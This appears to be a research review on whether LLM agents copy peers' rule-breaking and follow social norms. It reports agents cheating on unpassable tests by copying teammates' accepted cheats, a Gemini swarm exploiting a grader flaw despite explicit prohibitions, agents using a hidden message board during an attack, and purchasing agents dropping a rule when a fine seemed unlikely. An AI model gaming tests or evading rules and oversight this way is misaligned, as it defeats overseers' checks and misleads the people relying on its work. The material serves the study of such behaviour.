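| A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is labelled accepted, with no teammate's work in view | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
| A teammate as the source of an accepted cheat, instead of the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

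Showing agents an unsigned cheat plays the same role for actions as the speaker-free floor does for answers. It raised cheating by 13 percentage points, though with 60 agents in each group the true increase could be about 1 to 25. Attributing the same code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

The method may matter more than this suggests, because agents copy some examples more often than others. In a later comparison, they copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. In another experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the planted record contained a teammate's cheat but no labels and the instructions didn't mention acceptance. A cheat can therefore spread without any explicit sign that it is allowed, although this result doesn't separate the effect of the code from the effect of a teammate having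 supplied it.

The acceptance sentence by itself raised cheating by 38 points among agents who had seen nobody's work. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the 30 cheaters given the sentence worked alone, while the four not given it were in teams with an empty record. But agents working alone without the sentence cheated just as rarely in the first experiment, so being in a team is unlikely to explain the gap. The sentence also accounts for an apparent group effect. Agents in teams cheated in 33% of first-round cases, compared with 7% for agents alone, but only the team instructions had included the sentence.

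Vaid then changed the label on the cheat and left the code alone. Agents were much more likely to copy the cheat when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", had its acceptance reversed by an audit, or had no label. The odds ratio was 22.2, which would raise a copying rate of 50% to 96%. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected".

One edit added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater "was penalized", which cut copying from 96% to 68%. This edit changed more than permission, because agents could take the line as a sign that the cheat was wrong or as a warning that they might be caught. Information about enforcement also had a large effect in the purchasing experiment. When Okamoto and colleagues told agents that a peer company had been fined, the share of lawful recommendations rose from 8% to 92% for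 Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in two of the twelve models. An agent that responds to such news may be estimating its own chance of a fine rather than conforming.

In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic label and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats, 59 (34%) cheated. To interpret that figure, a tester needs a matched group that saw no cheat. In Vaid's other experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, agents who saw no cheat cheated about 6% of the time without the acceptance sentence and 44% with it. The 34% would mean that the rejected cheats still spread if the matched group's rate were 6%, but would show no spread if it were 44%.

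The third row of the table comes closest to isolating the teammate's effect, because the code and its acceptance were the same in both conditions. The teammate raised the rate by 14 percentage points, to 100%. The true effect could be larger, since the rate could not go any higher. An agent that sees its own earlier attempt may also cheat again for consistency. A better comparison would be an accepted cheat that isn't attributed to anyone.

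### Looking for permission inside a model

Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The method compares the model's average activations with and without a statement that cheating on the tests is permitted, and uses the difference as a scale. An agent working alone scores 0, and an agent that has read the statement scores 1. Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35.

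This modestly supports the permission explanation. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47), and most of the increase appeared without any label. Any text about cheating on tests may also raise the score. A statement that such cheating is forbidden would test this, because it mentions the same subject but should not raise the score.

### A teammate who cheats on a different task

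Agents can't copy a teammate's solution if each has a different task. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, used this design with 420 teams of three agents, drawn from seven models. The tasks again contained a test that no honest solution could pass. After all three agents had run their tests, a scripted fourth member either said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or posted nothing.

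Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the cheater's message, 62.9% when the fourth member was silent and 55.7% after the honest message. Compared with silence, the cheater's message raised cheating by 3.3 points, far less than an accepted cheat did in Vaid's record, while the honest message lowered it by 7.2 points.

Several features of the design help explain the small increase. All the agents read that the task would be accepted once every test passed (much like Vaid's acceptance sentence) and that their three previous attempts had failed, so cheating was common before any peer spoke. The averages also include models that almost always or almost never cheat, whatever their peers do. The effect was larger in models that had room to change, which is why the study's odds ratio of 1.96 looks stronger than the difference in percentages. The message also briefly mentioned the method, so even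 this design doesn't completely remove that information.

The message had a clearer effect on how agents justified themselves. After the cheater's message, 13.7% of the agents that cheated claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% when the fourth member was silent. A tester who scored only these statements would have found a fourfold increase, even though the rate of cheating hardly changed.

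Fully separating the three causes would require testing them in every combination. Agents would see either working code or only a report of the cheat, with or without the acceptance sentence, and the cheat would be attributed to a teammate or to nobody. Vaid's experiments cover many of these combinations but don't use the same problems, code and instructions throughout, so the measured effects can't simply be added up.

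### Whether the cheating carries over

To see whether the influence lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The new problem had no cheat to copy, but the agents' context still contained the first problem, the teammate's accepted cheat and their own submissions. Since most agents who see an accepted cheat go on to cheat, many were probably repeating their own earlier cheating. A tester could replace the agent's first submission with honest code in half the conversations to find out whether the teammate's example has a lasting effect when the agent has no cheat of its own to repeat.

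In Vaid's next experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes and no access to the earlier conversation. This is close to the test of lasting acceptance described earlier for agents that keep notes. The rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that difference is compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of 17 points. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to depend on the agent seeing the earlier conversation. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the notes recommended the cheat, or if a developer later trained a model on the accepted work.

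### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Another 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When they stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and those with none in 2%. The agents couldn't choose their neighbours, so the gap can't be explained by cheaters seeking each other out. But only the original cheater was planted, and later exposure depended on how other agents had behaved, so the 42-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of one neighbour's cheating.

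Some agents also cheated without seeing a cheater. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the unplanted agents in its network, so it can't account for all of the 11% that cheated in the first round. Seeing honest teammates fail may explain some of the rest. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The agents may have inferred from the failures that honest code wouldn't pass. A tester who gave one group a cheating teammate and the other an empty record would count this effect as imitation. The comparison group should see the same number of teammates, all of them honest.

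The spread didn't reach a new task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Warnings from honest agents

In teams whose record had no labels, a message from the cheater endorsing its approach made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating when it was sent and 54 of 84 when it wasn't. When an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 18. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

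Agents cheated less when the record contained more warnings. When they saw an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. But a warning had much less effect when the record showed that the grader had accepted the cheat. Then 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

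Where the objection appeared also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, explaining why it had stopped, had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note). The objections may also have differed in wording, but a later experiment was designed to compare a warning in the record directly with one in the chat.

These warnings repeated the rule and identified the faulty test, so they are not directly comparable to the partner who helped Asch's subjects disagree with the majority. Sending the same words as an unsigned system notice would show how much of the effect depends on the warning coming from a teammate.

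### The model that never copied

Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat accepted in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. It never cheated in these runs, but its true cheating rate on these problems could still be as high as about 3.5%, and the runs repeated a small set of problems. Even so, its cheating rate was far below GPT-5.6 Luna's.

A model can also score zero because it cannot copy a cheat. Hu and colleagues raise this possibility for several models in their experiments, where agents read passing code from a teammate that had learned to exploit the grader during training. Vaid's scoring makes this explanation unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised the faulty test and reported it.

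The models rank differently in the two studies, though. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied one type of exploit in 51.5% to 84.9% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. GPT-5.5 never exceeded 1%. The two studies used different model versions, instructions and exploits, so a low rate in one experiment is weak evidence that a model would resist a different kind of cheat.

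### When nobody controls the exposure

In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described a swarm of agents in which cheating spread without anyone planting it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The instructions forbade cheating and said it would earn zero credit. Every proof that passed the automatic grader went into a library that all the agents could read. The agents had legitimately solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the grader. Within half an hour, the swarm had used the flaw to get the other 34 past the grader.

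Of the 100 agents, nine cheated outright and five cheated after first refusing. Another 24 objected. Some of them audited the library, warned others or filed complaints, and one tested the flaw but declined to use it. The remaining 62 never noticed, so their honesty can't count as resistance. Among the 38 who knew, 14 (37%) cheated.

The five agents who changed their minds look most like conformists, but the case can't show why they changed. They had seen a working method and evidence that the grader accepted it. One concluded that the threatened punishment was "a bluff" after peers had cheated without consequences. The agents were also competing for a shrinking supply of problems, since each problem closed as soon as someone submitted an accepted proof. Given more time, some might have found and used the flaw by themselves. Running the same agents alone, with the same library entries but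 no names on them, would separate some of these causes. Another version could remove the competition by leaving solved problems open to everyone.

### Influence and selection in logs

Logs from a working system are also hard to interpret because the agents often choose what they read. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents are inclined to cheat, and half of those 20 will cheat whatever they see. The inclined agents tend to look for shortcuts, so 16 of them open a shared message board, while only eight of the other 80 do. The logs will show cheating by eight of the 24 readers (33%) and two of the 76 non-readers (3%), even though the board influenced nobody.

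Criminologists have long faced a selection problem when asking whether young people learn crime from their friends or choose friends like themselves. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* identifies the same problem in a real incident in which OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems. The agents used a hidden message board, and one justified continuing by citing what its peers were doing. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the behavior spread from one agent to another.

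Selection can also make whole communities look conformist. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 days of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with about 179,000 members. The forums' vocabularies grew further apart, and posts within many specialised forums became more alike. But the researchers found no significant convergence among long-standing members. Newcomers arrived with writing that already suited the forum, and those who fitted in stayed active longer. Comparing only the forums before and after would therefore make it look as if members were adopting local habits.

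Agents may also behave alike because something else affects all of them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that Moltbook agents' later posts did not, on average, become more similar to posts they had commented on. Where some similarity did appear, a shared event such as breaking news was a more likely cause than influence. In a coding team, if a faulty test blocks every honest solution, several agents may cheat within minutes of one another without having seen each other's work. The later ones would still look like followers in the logs because they cheated after the others.

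### When everyone leaves the problem to someone else

Teams can also go wrong through diffusion of responsibility, where each member does less about a problem because others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

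To find out why, the researchers had another model read every transcript and record whether the agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether the agent argued that the harm needed no fixing or that somebody else should fix it. The model had to support each "yes" with an exact quotation from the transcript. This is a useful safeguard, especially because the model had information about how the run ended, which could have biased its reading of the agents' behaviour.

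The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points:

$$\frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} = 84\%$$

On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap. Both figures are less certain than the gaps themselves, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but only observed which agents tested and fixed the program. Something else about a run, such as an easily noticed bug, could have led to both a fix and a better score.

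Diffusion of responsibility can look the same as conformity in a log. Suppose a programming agent ignores a fault after three teammates have ignored it. It may be following them, may never have run the finished program, or may think that whoever wrote that part should fix it. A reader can tell which from the transcript only if the agent explains itself, and many agents don't.

An experiment can test whether team size alone leads agents to cheat by varying the size while hiding what teammates do. Vaid did this with empty records, and cheating stayed near zero in teams of seven (none of 155 agents) and of 256 (two of 159). Team size alone therefore doesn't explain the cheating in those experiments. However, each of Vaid's agents had its own copy of the whole problem, so it had little responsibility to pass on to teammates.

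When agents divide the work, the tester should vary who is responsible for what. In the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the teams' average score by 26 points. The tester could give the agent under test this role in half the runs and, independently, show it teammates who either ignored the fault or tried to fix it. If the agent ignores the fault more often after its teammates have ignored it, even when fixing it is explicitly the agent's job, diffusion of responsibility is not a good explanation.

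## Testing whether an agent follows a rule or the group's practice

An agent that orders from a certified supplier may be obeying a written rule, copying the other offices, or doing what those offices approve of. In a well-run company all three lead to the same order, so the order doesn't show which of them the agent responded to. They can lead to different orders when, for example, a new rule requires a different supplier from the one every office uses. An agent that obeys the rule will switch the same day, while one that copies the other offices will switch only after they do.

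A test therefore has to use situations in which following the rule, following the group's practice and seeking approval would lead to different actions. Researchers have done this with people in several ways, but most of their methods need some adjustment for language models.

### Practice against approval in a littered garage

People litter more in a littered garage, which may be because one more handbill does little harm there or because they imitate other litterers. To test these explanations, Cialdini and colleagues had a confederate walk past each visitor, either empty-handed or dropping a handbill. In the littered garage, 54% of visitors littered after seeing the handbill fall and 32% when the confederate just walked by. In the clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. If visitors were copying the confederate, they should have littered more in both garages after seeing the handbill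 fall. The researchers proposed that the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people had done there.

The drop in the clean garage was not significant by itself. But in a later experiment in a student dormitory, a single piece of watermelon rind on an otherwise clean floor cut littering from 10.7% to 3.6%. This part of the theory is less secure than the rest. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the setting still affected behavior, but a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm.

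Another of the 1990 experiments set practice against approval. The garage was always heavily littered, but half the time the researchers had swept the litter into three piles, which suggested that somebody disapproved of it. The table gives the share of visitors who littered:

| | Litter spread around | Litter swept into piles |
|---|---|---|
| Confederate walked past | 33% | 29% |
| Confederate dropped a handbill | 45% | 18% |

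Sweeping lowered littering by 4 percentage points when nothing drew attention to the floor and by 27 when something did. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

$$(18 - 45) - (29 - 33) = -23$$

The difference between the rise from 33% to 45% and the fall from 29% to 18% was statistically significant, although neither change was significant on its own. Cialdini and colleagues point out a rival explanation. Someone who litters beside neat piles looks especially bad, and visitors may not have wanted to resemble that person. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a follow-up, found that drawing attention to disapproval of littering reduced it in both clean and littered places, while drawing attention to common practice had a much less general effect.

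A sentence about what teammates approve of may have no effect on an agent when it appears in the middle of a long prompt but a large effect when it appears next to the decision, so testers have to keep it in the same position in every condition.

### Preferences that depend on other people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe others follow it and believe others think one ought to follow it. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Someone who would return a lost wallet even if nobody else did and nobody cared is acting on a personal or moral rule.

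The experimenter changes the agent's expectations about the group one at a time and checks whether its behaviour changes with them. This test works whether or not the agent already acts as the group does. An agent that orders from certified suppliers whatever it learns about the other offices has an unconditional preference, even if all the other offices do the same.

To vary normative expectations, an experimenter must first know what a group approves of. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured this separately from behaviour. They described a choice in which one person decides how to split $10 with a stranger. In one version, the decider starts with the whole $10 and can give some away. In the other, each person starts with $5 and the decider can give or take. Both versions have the same eleven possible outcomes.

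The 199 participants rated each choice as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, which the researchers scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Participants earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly selected choice matched the most common rating in their session. The bonus therefore rewarded them for reporting what others would say instead of their own opinion. Ending up with $8 scored −0.44 on average when it meant giving $2 and −0.67 when it meant taking $3, although the outcome was the same.

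Krupka and Weber then used these ratings to explain what other people did when they made the choice with real money. They assumed that the value of an action $a$ to the decider is

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the money the decider ends up with, $V$ is how much the decider values it, $N(a)$ is the average rating and $\gamma$ is how much the decider cares about the norm. Across several experiments, people behaved as if they would give up about $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

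The method may work without a cash bonus, which means nothing to a language model. *On the Robustness of Social Norm Elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2021) reports experiments with more than 1,200 people in which unpaid questions about their beliefs produced much the same pattern of ratings as the paid method. Copies of one model will often give matching ratings because they share the same training, even if they have never been in a group together. A tester who uses this method on a team of agents should therefore compare their ratings with those of copies that have seen nothing of the team.

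### Obeying a rule at a cost

The remaining human measure is the closest to plain obedience. In *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) gave people a choice between two actions and told them that "the rule is" to take the one that cost them money. People made similar choices in five countries, and those who followed the rule more also tended to follow sharing norms when dividing money.

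*Why people follow rules* (2025) used a version in which participants move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light. They start with 20 units, worth $1, and lose one every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds, so waiting for it costs them 60 cents. The experiments also controlled whether breaking the rule harmed somebody else and whether following it brought a reward, since either would give people a reason to wait other than respect for the rule.

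Even this task doesn't completely isolate obedience. In an earlier paper, *Norms make preferences social* (2016), Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue that people who are sensitive to norms follow them as long as they see others doing the same. Someone who waits at the red light may be assuming that most people would wait. The researchers therefore treat the score as a measure of sensitivity to norms in general, which is broader than rule-following as defined here.

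The task would be easy to adapt for language-model agents. An agent with a limited number of steps could be given a written rule, with no reason, to use the slower of two equally good tools. No one seems to have published a run of this task with language models.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Most related work on language models tests whether they know what people approve of. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of 37 everyday behaviours in each of 15 situations. Models predicted the typical ratings better than individual people did. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in a given society would, on average, rate behaviours such as arguing at a party. A model could predict such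 ratings perfectly and still break the norms, so neither study tests whether models follow the norms they know.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) adapted Krupka and Weber's method by asking people to rate what a model should do when someone delegates a decision to it, so the ratings describe a human norm about models. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. It puts descriptive norms into the prompts of simulated social-media users to see whether they engage with posts differently, and it also varies how popular the posts appear to be. Popularity does not separate the two kinds of norm well, because it can mean both that many people did something and that they approved of it.

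*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can tell an enforced norm from a habit. A newcomer, based on the small model Gemma-3 4B, answers hard exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two established agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a norm it hasn't been told about. Otherwise they reply "No response." The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that the newcomer can't have learned them in training.

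A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions rarely followed the norm, even with a frontier model. It did better with an added component that analyzed the others' messages and edited the newcomer's draft to match. The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these as well, and the better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied. In one example, the rule the component wrote listed the one symbol the group required, along with another symbol and two words that it didn't require.

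Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside and the reason for a refusal is unclear. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited replies to 200 words and introduced habits that use up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a greater downside. The agents apparently didn't cut back in this way, and with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the editing role, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The fall in norm-following is hard to interpret, though, because a reply that opens with a sonnet may run out of words before it reaches the required phrase.

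The design also confounds enforcement with how common a behaviour is. Both established agents followed the norm, while each habit belonged to only one agent, so the norm was more common as well as enforced. Giving both agents the same unenforced habit would separate the two. A newcomer that learns to write "brimble" may also be treating the word as a password, since it loses useful help when it is refused. Its behaviour would then depend on the penalty, not on approval as such.

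### Twelve models and one certification rule

The same difficulty affects the toner-buying experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, which gives the agent both a written rule and news about peers. The agent reads about the environmental regulation in a note from the legal department. The three uncertified suppliers charge $2,800 to $3,100 and deliver within three days. The two certified ones charge $5,200 and $5,800, take at least a week and have slightly worse reviews. Each of the twelve models received each version of the request 25 times.

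The test used three wordings of the regulation and four descriptions of its enforcement, which ranged from no mention of a fine to a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. Across the twelve combinations, the average share of recommendations that went to a certified supplier ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

That range exaggerates how often the models disobeyed a rule. In a third of the versions, the note added that the regulation was not mandatory and the agent could use any supplier, so recommending a cheap one broke no rule. When the note said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models recommended a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of runs. The models' average rates of recommending a certified supplier under this wording, across all four levels of enforcement, run from 77%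 to 100%.

To test the effect of peers, the researchers used a vaguer note, which said that a regulation covered such purchases but not what it required. They then added a short message about the company's Austin office. These are the shares of certified recommendations for six of the models when the note described an audit as unlikely and the fine as $2,400:

| Model | No news | Peer fined | Peer escaped an audit | Peer complied and passed an audit |
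|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 100% | 6% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 79% | 4% | 62% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 16% | 24% | 4% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 80% | 16% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 92% | 4% | 60% |

GPT-OSS-120B recommended certified suppliers almost regardless of the news, so it shows no sign here of a conditional preference by Bicchieri's test. The other five models clearly responded to the news.

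News of an escaped audit significantly lowered the rate in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super and Grok 4.1 Fast. That count probably understates the effect, because several models' rates were already too low to fall much. Grok's rate fell only from 8% to 4% in the version shown in the table, but from 60% to 8% when the note mentioned no fine. GLM isn't one of the two, but its rate fell from 48% to 8% when the note described a medium fine.

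### Why a fined peer is weak evidence of a norm

Grok's response to the fined peer could be a matter of money alone. The cheapest certified supplier costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so breaking the rule saves money as long as

$$q F < 2400$$

where $q$ is the probability of a fine and $F$ is its size. With the $2,400 fine in the note, breaking the rule never costs more than following it, even if an audit is certain. The message about the fined office, as the researchers print it, gives the fine as $4,800. At that price, following the rule is cheaper once the probability exceeds one half, and news of an actual fine in another office makes a high probability easier to believe.

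The message also explains the rule. The vague note never stated that buying from an uncertified supplier was a violation, but an agent could learn this from the news that an office had just paid a fine for it. The message ends with the legal department saying to keep the case in mind, which is close to an instruction. The increase can't be imitation, because the peer broke the rule, and an agent that copied it would have recommended certified suppliers less often after the message.

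News of a peer that complied is better evidence than news of a fined peer, because it gives the agent an example to follow. GLM hardly reacted to the fined peer but went from 16% to 62% after the compliant one, with a similar rise at every other level of enforcement. Fear of a fine is unlikely to explain the rise, since news of an actual fine had little effect. However, the message about the compliant peer also mentions an audit and says the legal department "was happy", so the increase could come from the example, the approval or both.

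In another experiment, Okamoto and colleagues came close to comparing practice with approval. One message said that local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers, which mainly signals disapproval. Another said that a few competitors had started to require certification and that it was becoming standard, which mainly signals practice. When no fine was mentioned, the models recommended certified suppliers in 94% of runs after the first message, 80% after the second, and 69% when they had only the regulation. With the small fine, the averages were about 82%, 64% and 45%.

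The paper describes these messages as replacing the regulation, but the results varied with the size of the fine, which suggests that the regulation was still in the prompt. Approval seems to have had more influence than practice, but the two messages weren't equally strong. "A few" competitors is weak evidence of a common practice, while public criticism also threatens the company's reputation. Because the two messages never appeared together, the experiment can't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

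### Crossing practice with approval

A two-by-two design solves this by telling the agent about both practice and approval in every run. In the purchasing task, the agent could read that nine of the ten other offices bought from a certified supplier last quarter, or that only one did. It would also read that nine of the ten office managers think offices should do so, or that only one does. The agent needs both facts because, if told only that a practice is common, it may guess that managers approve of it, and if told only that managers approve, it may guess that the practice is common.

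Everything else stays the same across versions. The certified supplier costs $2,400 more, with equal quality and delivery. The written rule states exactly what it requires. Each version includes the same sentences about enforcement, for example that there are no audits or fines, and about who will see the order. A label such as "accepted" in Vaid's coding experiments would not be a suitable approval cue, because it shows what a grader lets through rather than what teammates think.

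Here is an invented set of results, as the share of runs in which the agent recommends the certified supplier:

| | Few managers approve | Most managers approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Few offices do it** | $p_{00}$ = 30% | $p_{01}$ = 60% |
| **Most offices do it** | $p_{10}$ = 50% | $p_{11}$ = 90% |

The effect of practice is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of approval is the average difference between the columns:

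$$\text{practice} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{10} - p_{00}) + (p_{11} - p_{01})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 30) = 25$$

$$\text{approval} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{01} - p_{00}) + (p_{11} - p_{10})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 + 40) = 35$$

The interaction is how much more practice matters when most managers approve:

$$\text{interaction} = (p_{11} - p_{01}) - (p_{10} - p_{00}) = 30 - 20 = 10$$

All three are in percentage points. The interaction needs far more data than the other two. With $n$ independent runs in each cell, its standard error is

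$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum runs over the four cells. For these rates and 100 runs per cell, that is 8.9 points, twice the standard error of either main effect. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about −7 to 27, so the tester couldn't tell it from zero. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size would take about 620 runs per cell. With 25 runs per cell, as in the purchasing experiment, only a very large interaction would show up.

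It is still worth measuring, because the two main effects can be misleading without it. Consider four agents that behave in simple ways:

| What the agent responds to | Neither | Practice only | Approval only | Both | Practice effect | Approval effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither practice nor approval | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
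| Approval | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| The two together | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The last agent has practice and approval effects of 30 points each, but practice and approval change its behavior only when both are present. It behaves as Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires, which can be seen only from the interaction between the two.

A ceiling can also create an interaction. Suppose practice raises the rate of certified recommendations from 50% to 80% when few managers approve and from 80% to 94% when most do. The interaction is −16 percentage points, which looks as if approval weakened the effect of practice. But the odds of a certified recommendation rise from 1 to 4 in the first case and from 4 to about 16 in the second, so practice multiplies them by about four both times. A tester should calculate the interaction in both percentage points and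 odds, and be cautious about one that appears only in percentage points.

### Adding the rule and checking the cues

The first agent in the table may be following the rule, or it may just prefer certified suppliers. To find out which, the tester has to repeat all four cells without the written rule. If the agent's rate of choosing certified suppliers falls from 95% to 10%, the rule caused the difference. The comparison is most informative in the cell where few offices comply and few managers approve, because the group there gives the agent no reason to follow the rule. If an agent recommends the certified supplier in 30% of those runs with the rule and 5% without it, the rule alone accounts for the 25-point difference.

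Repeating the design with several price differences would show how much the agent will spend to follow the managers' views. Suppose it switches to the cheaper supplier at a difference of $1,000 when few managers approve of the more expensive one, and at $1,800 when most do. The added approval is then worth $800 in this task. Krupka and Weber made a similar kind of estimate for people and got $5, but the agent is spending the company's money. The figure may be much lower for the same model if its instructions stress saving money.

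The design doesn't show why the group's practice affects the agent. Nine offices that buy from a certified supplier may know something about its service or may have read the regulation more carefully, so an agent that follows them could be using their choice as evidence. The tester can make this less likely by telling the agent that the other offices have no information it lacks. The approval of nine managers may also suggest that the purchase is wise, so the tester should also say that the managers don't know the suppliers.

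Finally, the cues may change beliefs they were not supposed to change. In separate runs, the tester can show an agent each of the four versions and ask it to estimate how many offices comply, how many managers approve and how likely a fine is. The first two estimates should follow the cues. If the agent rates a fine as more likely when most managers approve, even though it is told in every version that there are no fines, part of the approval effect may again be due to deterrence.

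## Testing whether a group of agents has a norm of its own

In the purchasing and voting experiments, the other offices and the people at the meeting existed only as text in the prompt. An agent could learn from that text what a group did or approved of, but its actions could not change the group. To find out whether agents develop norms of their own, a tester needs several live agents whose choices affect one another.

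A group of agents may behave uniformly without having a norm. For example, ten copies of a model may all name a file the same way only because they share the same training. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for telling norms from other kinds of uniformity. The tests build on a framework for studying norms in animals, which is based on how a group behaves and requires no assumptions about what its members think.

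### Regularity, maintenance and different outcomes

The regularity test checks whether the group's behaviour becomes more uniform. If ten agents start with ten ways of naming files and still have ten at the end, there is no regularity to explain.

The maintenance test checks whether the uniformity depends on how members react to one another. The agents must be able to influence each other, and each must have a stake (something it acts as if it cares about) that the others can affect through reward or punishment. The tester removes the agents' ability to reward or punish each other and sees whether the uniformity disappears. For example, if agents reject teammates' files with unusual names, the tester could make the system accept every file.

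If the behaviour persists, the environment may be producing it. Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water source whether or not the others do, and agents may all use the same tool because each has found it to be the fastest. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding. The agents may also have learned the behaviour in training, which makes it an "emulated regularity". Or the members of the group may have first kept to the behaviour because of each other's reactions and later continued without those reactions, as people do with norms they have internalised. This still counts as normative, so the tester has to know how the behaviour began.

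In the different-outcomes test, researchers repeat the experiment from similar starting conditions to see whether groups can settle on different behaviours. For example, countries have adopted different sides of the road for driving, though either works equally well. If every run ends the same way, Anagnou and Salge call the result social scaffolding, because the structure of the interaction fixed the outcome. Their example is high-frequency trading firms competing for speed. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. No firm would have paid for this speed without competitors, but in every market of this kind, competition pushes firms toward the fastest speed that technology allows.

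Pricing algorithms in a simulated market, by contrast, learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

### Stakes inherited from training

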